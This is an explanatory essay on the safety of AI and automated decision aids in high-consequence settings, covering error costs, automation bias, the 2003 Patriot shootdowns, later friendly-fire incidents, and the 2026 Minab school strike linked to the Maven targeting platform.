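# The safety of AI systems that recommend critical decisions

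## When a machine's recommendation becomes a safety matter

A decision recommendation is an output of a computer system that proposes or ranks actions, or that gives an assessment on which someone then acts. Examples include a program's warning that a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate and a scheduling tool's output showing an air traffic controller where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing order. Engineers wrote the rules for the earliest systems by hand. Many newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program fits a statistical model to a large set of past examples and the model then gives outputs for new cases. The program derives the rule that connects a case to an output from those examples, and in many models the rule is too complex for anyone to read through and check before the system goes into use.

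Most recommendations do little damage when they are wrong. A bad film suggestion wastes an evening. A high-consequence setting is one in which a single wrong decision can cause death, serious injury or harm on a comparable scale. A good average record is weak reassurance in such a setting. Engineers who build bridges, aircraft and reactors have long had methods for dealing with rare, severe failures, and much of the work on the safety of machine recommendations applies those methods to learning systems.

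### Who decides, and how fast

When a human-machine team makes a decision, the person can accept, change or refuse the system's advice. In autonomous operation, the system's choice takes effect without a person's approval, and someone may or may not be able to stop it in time.

Authorities classify systems by the role they leave to people. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes four levels. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, and at level 2 it takes some decisions or actions itself under human oversight. At level 3 it runs with little or no human intervention in real time, and the user may be remote or absent, according to EASA's (2026) announcement of its latest draft guidance. For weapons, a US Department of Defense directive in force since 2012 describes an autonomous system as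 one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that this definition depends on the human's role, not the hardware, and that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. Other writers speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people often use these terms interchangeably with several others. A human on the loop supervises a system that operates autonomously and will act unless the human intervenes.

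Labels of this sort can hide how much freedom the person has. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) sets out five categories that US military engineers use to classify software by its control over a hazard. Software is "influential" if an operator uses its information to decide but need not act on it to avoid an accident. A display that demands an immediate, predetermined response is two categories higher, among the "semi-autonomous" systems, even though the display takes no physical action itself. The US Food and Drug Administration reasons similarly, holding that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when the software serves time-critical decisions, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, which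 matters because people who are free to refuse advice gain little from that freedom if they have no time to use it.

### Safety as risk plus uncertainty

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) borrows a definition from the theory of engineering safety, in which making a system safe means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harms.

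An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so minor annoyances are not safety matters. Risk is the expected severity, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, and it leaves the probabilities themselves unknown or only partly known.

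Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player decides under risk because the odds are known, while someone choosing between two dinner parties has no odds to work from and decides under uncertainty. Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can represent every kind of ignorance. Hansson defends it with the example of an imaginary shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still install them, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

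Hansson notes that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is mistaken. So even if this engineer has merely put a probability on the calculation being faulty, as a defender of pure probability could argue, it is unclear where that probability would come from. Learning systems have the same difficulty, since a model's confidence estimate comes from the same training that may have gone wrong.

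Standard machine learning addresses risk and leaves epistemic uncertainty aside. Its target is the average loss of a model h:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here X stands for the known features of a case, Y for the true answer, and h(X) for the model's output. L is the loss, a number that expresses how bad it is to output h(X) when the truth is Y. E denotes the average over all cases that could occur, weighted by how probable they are. Developers do not know those probabilities, so they minimise the average over m training examples instead:

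R_emp(h) = (1/m) × (L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ))

This procedure benefits safety because it gives engineers an explicit quantity to optimise, which other branches of engineering seldom have, and because lowering the average loss tends to lower the probability of harm. But Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why it does not ensure safety.

The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model is used on, a difference called distribution shift. In robotic surgery, for example, researchers have trained models on elementary suturing by expert surgeons, but real operations involve a far wider range of actions and surgeons of varying skill. Statistical corrections exist, but they require some knowledge of both distributions, and often nobody has it.

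Even when the training examples come from the right distribution, they barely cover its rare regions, so the model's output there depends on assumptions built into the learning method, with hardly any data to correct them. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a self-driving Tesla that struck a truck, causing the first known death in over 130 million miles driven with that system. The truck's high white trailer stood across the road against a bright sky, an unusual combination of ordinary features.

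The last reason is that an average describes a very long run of cases, and no single hospital or ship's crew sees that many. Suppose a system makes a fatal error once in 1,000 cases and a small clinic uses it on 100 patients. The average is a tenth of a death per clinic, but about nine in ten such clinics will see no fatal error and the rest will see at least one.

All three problems shrink with more data. An advertising company can train on billions of clicks and test on millions more. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that applications with more harmful failures tend to be more uncertain, so the average loss is least informative in the applications where people most need to rely on it.

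### Counting errors and weighing them

The formula also does not specify what L measures. Developers often use the number of errors or the distance between the output and the truth, but neither has a fixed relation to the harm done to people.

Suppose two models watch for emergencies in 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real emergencies. A miss is a real emergency without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without an emergency. Assume that each miss causes 100 units of harm and each false alarm causes 1. Model A makes 20 errors, 10 of them misses, which cause 10 × 100 + 10 × 1 = 1,010 units of harm. Model B makes 50 errors, two and a half times as many, but only 1 is a miss, so they cause 1 × 100 + 49 × 1 = 149 units of harm, about a seventh as much.

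Two further measures show the difference. Sensitivity (called recall in machine learning) is the share of true cases that a system detects. Positive predictive value (called precision) is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table adds a useless third model that never raises an alarm.

| | Errors | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
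| Model A | 20 | 98% | 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 1,010 |
| Model B | 50 | 95% | 1 | 49 | 98% | 50% | 149 |
| No alarms | 50 | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0% | none | 5,000 |

Model B and the silent model have the same accuracy. The ranking of A and B depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but it holds over a wide range, since B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad. B also has the lower average loss here, so the example shows a problem with counting all errors equally, not with averaging itself. A developer who weights the errors correctly in L still has the three problems above.

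Real results show the same pattern, though less clearly. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes one example in her talk *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022). A student, Daniel Edwards, trained three kinds of model to predict whether a ship with a laser weapon would defeat a simulated drone swarm. The dangerous error is predicting a win when the ship would lose. When the ship fired at the closest drone first, the least accurate model was right in 27 of 35 runs and made no dangerous errors, while the most accurate was right in 30 and made two. When the ship fired at the armed drone first, the most accurate model made one dangerous error and the least accurate made three. With so few runs, chance could account for much of this, but the figures do show that a commander could not have decided which model to prefer from accuracy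 alone.

Model B also has a weakness, because half its alarms are false, and that proportion rises as emergencies get rarer. If only 5 cases in 1,000 were real emergencies, and B kept its sensitivity and its rate of false alarms among healthy cases, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse, which means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that many false alarms occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition was.

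Disuse can erase Model B's advantage. Suppose staff come to ignore one in five of its alarms, true and false alike. About 10 of the 49 emergencies it detects then go unanswered, and the total cost rises to roughly 1,120, which is higher than Model A's when staff respond to every alarm. The cost of a false alarm is therefore not fixed at 1, because each one also makes staff less likely to respond to the next alarm.

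### How these systems fail

Johnson sorts AI applications by the severity of their consequences. Type A applications support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as those about medical treatment or military tactics, and safety is paramount. Type B applications, such as spam filters and targeted advertising, operate at large scale with low consequences. The division is a sensible guide to where effort should go, but it sorts whole applications, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that errors in the same system may be harmful in some cases and trivial in others.

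Johnson's talk and *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a research summary from the same group (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), list failure modes for Type A systems. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system, or the people and machine together, can go wrong. The simplest is a faulty output, which may be wrong, persistently biased in one direction, or based on uncertain data. Some faulty outputs appear only over time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a light that turns green when a measurement exceeds 50% and red otherwise. Near 50%, tiny fluctuations make the light flicker between opposite signals, although each signal is correct on its own.

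Operators can also cause failures by trusting a system too much or too little, ignoring it, misreading its recommendations, or feeding errors into it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite other available evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Part of that gap may reflect the help that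 the other group got from correct advice, which a comparison between wrong advice and no advice would rule out. Still, the gap appeared even though the physicians were trained and free to disregard the chatbot.

The same flaw can cause both overtrust and disuse. Larwood and colleagues describe an imaginary airport where software recommends a landing order that controllers cannot understand in the time available. One controller accepts it blindly, while another stops looking at the recommendations after several such episodes.

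In automatic mode, a poor choice takes effect with no one in a position to catch it. Johnson and colleagues also list hostile acts by an adversary, who can feed corrupt data into a system, jam it, steal its information, or take control of it. A hijacked system may look normal to its operator, so an attacker gains more when the operator has learned to trust it.

Johnson groups the causes of these failures by when they arise. Before deployment, developers may train on data that omit whole scenarios or contain few unusual ones, or on data that are biased, corrupted or wrongly labelled. They may choose an unsuitable algorithm, or optimise the model for the wrong objective, as a developer who picked Model A for its accuracy would. They may also have no criterion for how much training data is enough. During use, the causes are uncertain or corrupted live data, situations too complex for the system,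 outputs that nobody can explain, operator error and attacks. Overfitting involves both periods, because a model that fits its training examples so closely that it learns their accidental features as well as their general pattern later makes errors on new cases.

A developer can look for causes of the earlier kind on the test bench, but most of the later ones can be found only by monitoring the system after it goes into service. This is why EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect shifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour in operation.

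In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) warns against relying too heavily on lists of causes. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that a search for root causes tends to isolate a technical fault or an operator's mistake and miss the arrangement that let them combine. One of Dobbe's examples is the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida that killed the car's driver. Tesla's first statement said that neither the automation nor the driver had noticed the trailer. American accident investigators found that the designers had not built the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. Either fact alone might not have been fatal. Leveson's lesson, in Dobbe's wording, is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part can work as its makers intended within an arrangement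 that kills someone, and an unreliable part can be harmless if something else contains its errors.

### Four kinds of remedy

Engineers in older fields have many ways to contain errors. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a machine learning counterpart to each group, and Johnson adopted the same four groups for military decision aids.

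Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship that doesn't use hydrogen, for example, has no risk of a hydrogen fire. In a learning system, the hazard is often a misleading pattern in the training data, and developers can remove it by using models that people can read and by dropping features that do not cause the outcome. An IBM team predicting which employees would resign insisted on readable rules, and found that some of them depended on contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. The pattern was real in the old data but would not hold in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that fitting a separate explanation to an unreadable model afterwards does not give the same assurance, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the output. Readable models may, however, score lower on standard tests.

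A safety reserve is extra capacity beyond the expected need. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can bear twice the greatest load that engineers expect. For a learning system, let θ stand for whatever the developer does not know about the conditions of use, let R(h, θ) be the average loss of model h, and let R*(θ) be the lowest average loss that any model could reach if θ were known. The developer then chooses the model h that minimizes the worst shortfall, which is the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ). Such a model gives up some performance under the expected conditions to perform tolerably under bad ones. An alarm level can also include a reserve. With the costs of 100 and 1 from the example above, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A designer who suspects that the model's probabilities may be half what they should be can set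 the alarm at 0.5% and accept more false alarms. Johnson also counts careful checking of training data as a safety reserve. Checking is worth doing, but it reduces uncertainty and does not leave a margin for the uncertainty that remains.

Safe failure means a system stays safe when it stops working. For example, the dead man's handle halts a train if the driver falls asleep. Some learning systems decline to answer when they are unsure and pass the case to a person. This handover takes time, so Varshney and Alemzadeh think that where a machine acts within milliseconds, only devices like the dead man's handle, which stop the operation in a reasonable way, can be used.

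Procedural safeguards, such as warning signs beside dangerous machines, operator training and audits, are not part of a system's core design. The European Union's AI Act adds legal requirements for human oversight. EASA cautions that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

Hansson supplies a stricter test for the human role, based on how engineers design safety barriers. They arrange barriers in chains and try to make each one independent of the others, so that if one fails the next still works. If a machine's diagnosis sways the physician who reviews it, as seems to have happened in the Pakistani trial, the physician is not an independent second barrier, and the two tend to fail on the same cases.

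Design can restore some of the physician's independence from the machine. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings, which determined the light's color, were averaged from three other language models. They helped because those models did not share all of ChatGPT's errors. If all four models had made the same error on a case, the physician would have seen a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

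## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: seconds to overrule the machine

A second check protects people only if it can catch what the first one missed. In the Iraq war of 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system had several checks between radar detection and missile launch, and twice they all failed. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software sorted radar tracks using rules written by engineers, not machine learning, so investigators could later read the rules and identify their faults.

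A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the radar tracks. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an interception. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, where software is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

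### From radar track to launch

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, describes what happened as the pilot began to descend.

The battery's radar tracked the jet, and the computer compared its flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

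The crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. The battery queried the track electronically and got no reply, and the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

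The electronic query is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. A ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft had an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit displays might not have shown. Ground crew had tested the IFF successfully before the engines started. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Mode 1 might have given the Tornado another chance to identify itself, unless the same power failure had disabled both modes. The software also used a missing reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the missing reply gave the crew no independent reason to believe the symbol.

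Other units might have had better information, but the battery could barely contact them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone. The board suspected that the poor link also explained the missing Mode 1 codes. If so, the delayed shipment weakened two of the checks.

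That left the crew's own judgement. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In exercises, they faced generic threats and spent little time on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation, by US Central Command, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British board listed that failure, in British equipment, as only one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful for prevention, because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the Patriot's broad criteria for classifying threats would still have endangered the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

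### An order that launched a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The software could then select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as one launcher was ready, it fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile near the expected intercept point and locked on to an F/A-18 there instead.

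The new safeguard put a human decision before the launch, but tied it to a switch whose effect depended on a setting elsewhere. The officer could therefore give the final approval without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. Both shootdowns killed people on Patriot's own side, and together they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. Friendly flights outnumbered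 enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a very low error rate produced deaths. The board thought that largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to these conditions.

It was also "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4, which had performed badly in many training exercises. A crew that treats a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile is relying on the aircraft's equipment to work, as well as its own.

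### Supervision as a demanding job

Hawley argues that automation gives people a different job, which most people do badly, contrary to the common view that it leaves them with less to do and so requires less skill. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and understand the wider situation well enough to know when to step in.

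Operators who rarely control a system themselves lose skill and are slower to notice trouble and take over. Yet they need to understand the system deeply, because they must recognise cases its designers did not foresee. Simulators are of limited help, since the extreme situations in which people must intervene are the hardest to reproduce. By this analysis, crews needed more training and experience, but the Army reduced both after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, which a member of the Army's later inquiry said had predicted everything that happened.

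Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew will almost always let the machine's choice stand. Hawley also doubts that anyone knows what adequate training would be, and considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, better training is only a partial remedy. Hawley still wants it, with hard cases in place of rote drills, and accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks that would overwhelm human operators. The evidence comes from long experience and accident analysis, which cannot isolate the effect of a machine's advice as controlled experiments on automation bias can.

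Some organisations run dangerous systems with few accidents. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, other researchers studied how staff at nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids avoided accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These high-reliability organisations investigate near misses and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They employ people with different expertise so that someone will offer a rival interpretation of an odd event. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone can halt the work.

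Patriot units had few of these habits. Crews reported close calls in 1991, and similar incidents occurred in later tests, but the Army did not act on them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. However, research on high-reliability organisations began with ones that had good records, so it is hard to tell how much their habits contributed to those records.

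Dietterich's rule is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and got 234 correct matches and 2,451 false ones. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage even that proportion of errors if staff checked every alarm, but an officer whose body camera raised the same alarm during an armed confrontation could not. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide and hardly any outside information, so its position was closer to the officer's.

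### Remedies, and the losses of 2024 to 2026

The quickest remedy was to require batteries to get specific authorisation for every launch, even in self-defence. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed this rule after the F/A-18 was lost. Hawley says it effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

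The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of tracks between units, and software and displays that gave operators more control.

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to the launch decision and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it hardly lengthened their training and still reassigned people before they became expert. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Teaching crews to doubt the software also carries a risk, because a crew that rejects a correct warning may let a missile through. *Evaluation of the Safety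 Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists distrust among the hazards of future AI aids for air and missile defence.

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that combines a ship's radar tracks and controls its weapons. Dietterich cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's report that the Navy afterwards adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

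In December 2024 one of those cruisers, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The IFF system was malfunctioning, and the crew on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without an order to cease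 fire.

Automation therefore contributed to this loss, mainly by giving the crew poor information. The accounts describe the captain deciding to fire, not Aegis launching on its own. A Navy official said the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis defects. The investigation nevertheless held the captain responsible, finding that the available information did not justify firing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, too little challenge from the crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the software. Both sets of causes matter, since the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and its crew had had little chance to learn what normal traffic looked like or which of their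 instruments were failing.

The Gettysburg case is weak evidence against high-reliability practices, since investigators found that several were missing that night. It does suggest that a navy cannot adopt these practices once and assume they will last.

In March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described a single aircraft firing three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If that is right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case is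 not evidence that automated air defence failed.

### When the adviser is learned

Programmers could have narrowed Patriot's criteria by editing them, but correcting a learned model usually means finding better examples and training it again. In the Naval Postgraduate School study of a laser-armed ship and drone swarms, whose results Johnson presented, Edwards generated the examples with a war game (*Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms*, 2021).

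The simulated ship could follow either of two firing rules. Under the proximity rule, it shot at the nearest drone, whatever its type. Under the threat rule, it shot only at drones that could damage it, and ignored scouts and fighters, which could not. Across 273 simulated battles, the ship survived 66% of those fought under the proximity rule and 89% of those fought under the threat rule. A commander would still want the proximity rule whenever the ship was going to survive anyway, because other forces would have to deal with any scouts and fighters it ignored.

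Edwards compared three types of model for predicting survival from the firing rule and the number of drones of each type. A decision tree classifies each case through a series of simple questions, a random forest combines many trees, and logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Edwards tested them on 69 new battles, 35 under the proximity rule and 34 under the threat rule. In the table, "missed losses" are the dangerous errors, in which a model predicted a win but the battle was lost.

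| Model | Proximity rule: correct out of 35 | Proximity rule: missed losses | Threat rule: correct out of 34 | Threat rule: missed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 27 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| Random forest | 29 | 1 | 32 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 30 | 2 | 27 | 3 |

Edwards preferred the tree. It got 60 battles right, one fewer than the random forest, but it missed only one loss, while the forest missed three.

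Edwards then added the test battles to the training data, retrained the tree and tested it on 69 more battles. It missed eight losses. Some of the new swarms were unlike anything in the training data. In one, fighters screened a large group of explosive-laden drones long enough for them to reach the ship. In another, 23 missile-carrying drones attacked behind a similar screen. The training data included battles in which these drones attacked alone and the ship beat them easily. This is a small-scale distribution shift, caused only by a new mix of familiar drones. Although a decision tree is among the easiest models to read, the gap became apparent only in the new battles.

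The thesis reports a final accuracy of 96% on 420 battles, after a further round of training on what were apparently the same 420, including all the earlier tests. If so, the score measures how well the model fits cases it has already seen and is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

The thesis uses "false positive" in two opposite ways. In the detailed results it means a predicted loss that turned out to be a win, while in the conclusion it means a predicted win that turned out to be a loss. The conclusion gives the rate of the second, dangerous kind of error as 2.1%, but the detailed results put it at 1.7%. The difference is trivial here, though an officer choosing a model by its false positive rate could end up minimising the wrong error.

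### How much testing can prove

The tree's best result was 33 correct out of 34, or 97%. To see how much that establishes, suppose the model's true error rate is p and the test battles are independent. The probability of seeing at most one error in 34 battles is

(1 − p)³⁴ + 34p(1 − p)³³

With p at 15.3%, this comes to 2.5%. A model that errs in about one battle in seven would still do this well once in 40 attempts. Applying the same 2.5% cut-off at the other end gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 0.1% to 15%. The tree missed no losses in its 35 proximity battles, but even so, the same method allows a true rate of missed losses as high as 10%.

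Suppose a navy wants to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of n tests without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less, which requires 29,956 tests without a failure. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the error rate to be excluded. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests. A standard of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, since a system that wrongly shot down one friendly flight in 10,000 would have destroyed about four aircraft in the Iraq war.

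A simulator can in principle run 30,000 battles, but the result would hold only for swarms drawn the same way as the test swarms, and Edwards's second test showed how much a new mixture can matter. The result would also hold only for the simulated ship, which Edwards describes as a simplified model that does not match any real laser weapon. Retraining produces a new model whose error rate may differ, so the earlier tests apply only partly to it. Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing where engineers can state exactly which outputs a system must never give for which inputs.

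## The Minab school strike of 2026: out-of-date data in a fast targeting system

People and software can apply a rule against attacking schools only to buildings that their records identify as schools. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. American records still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

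The strike came at around 10:45 a.m. local time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, by the legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), gives a toll of at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. A Bloomberg investigation published in September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, put the toll at more than 150, including 123 children, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026). In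 July there was still no complete list of the dead, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

Good evidence indicates that the United States was responsible for the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion, and that satellite images and verified videos supported it. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

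### What the Maven Smart System does

The American military planned its opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents to describe how staff use the system.

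The platform first combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Analysts once had to consult separate systems and even carry printouts between terminals. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

It also nominates targets using image-recognition models, which search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person is supposed to check the label. Once someone has chosen a target, an algorithm matches it with weapons, ranking the available aircraft or other forces by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack in the same program. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, has supplied the platform's text functions, such as answering analysts' questions and summarising documents.

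CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In earlier exercises, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it gives no count of wrong targets to support this.

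Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools and said that humans always make the final decision on a target, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. By his description, Maven and its users form a human-machine team.

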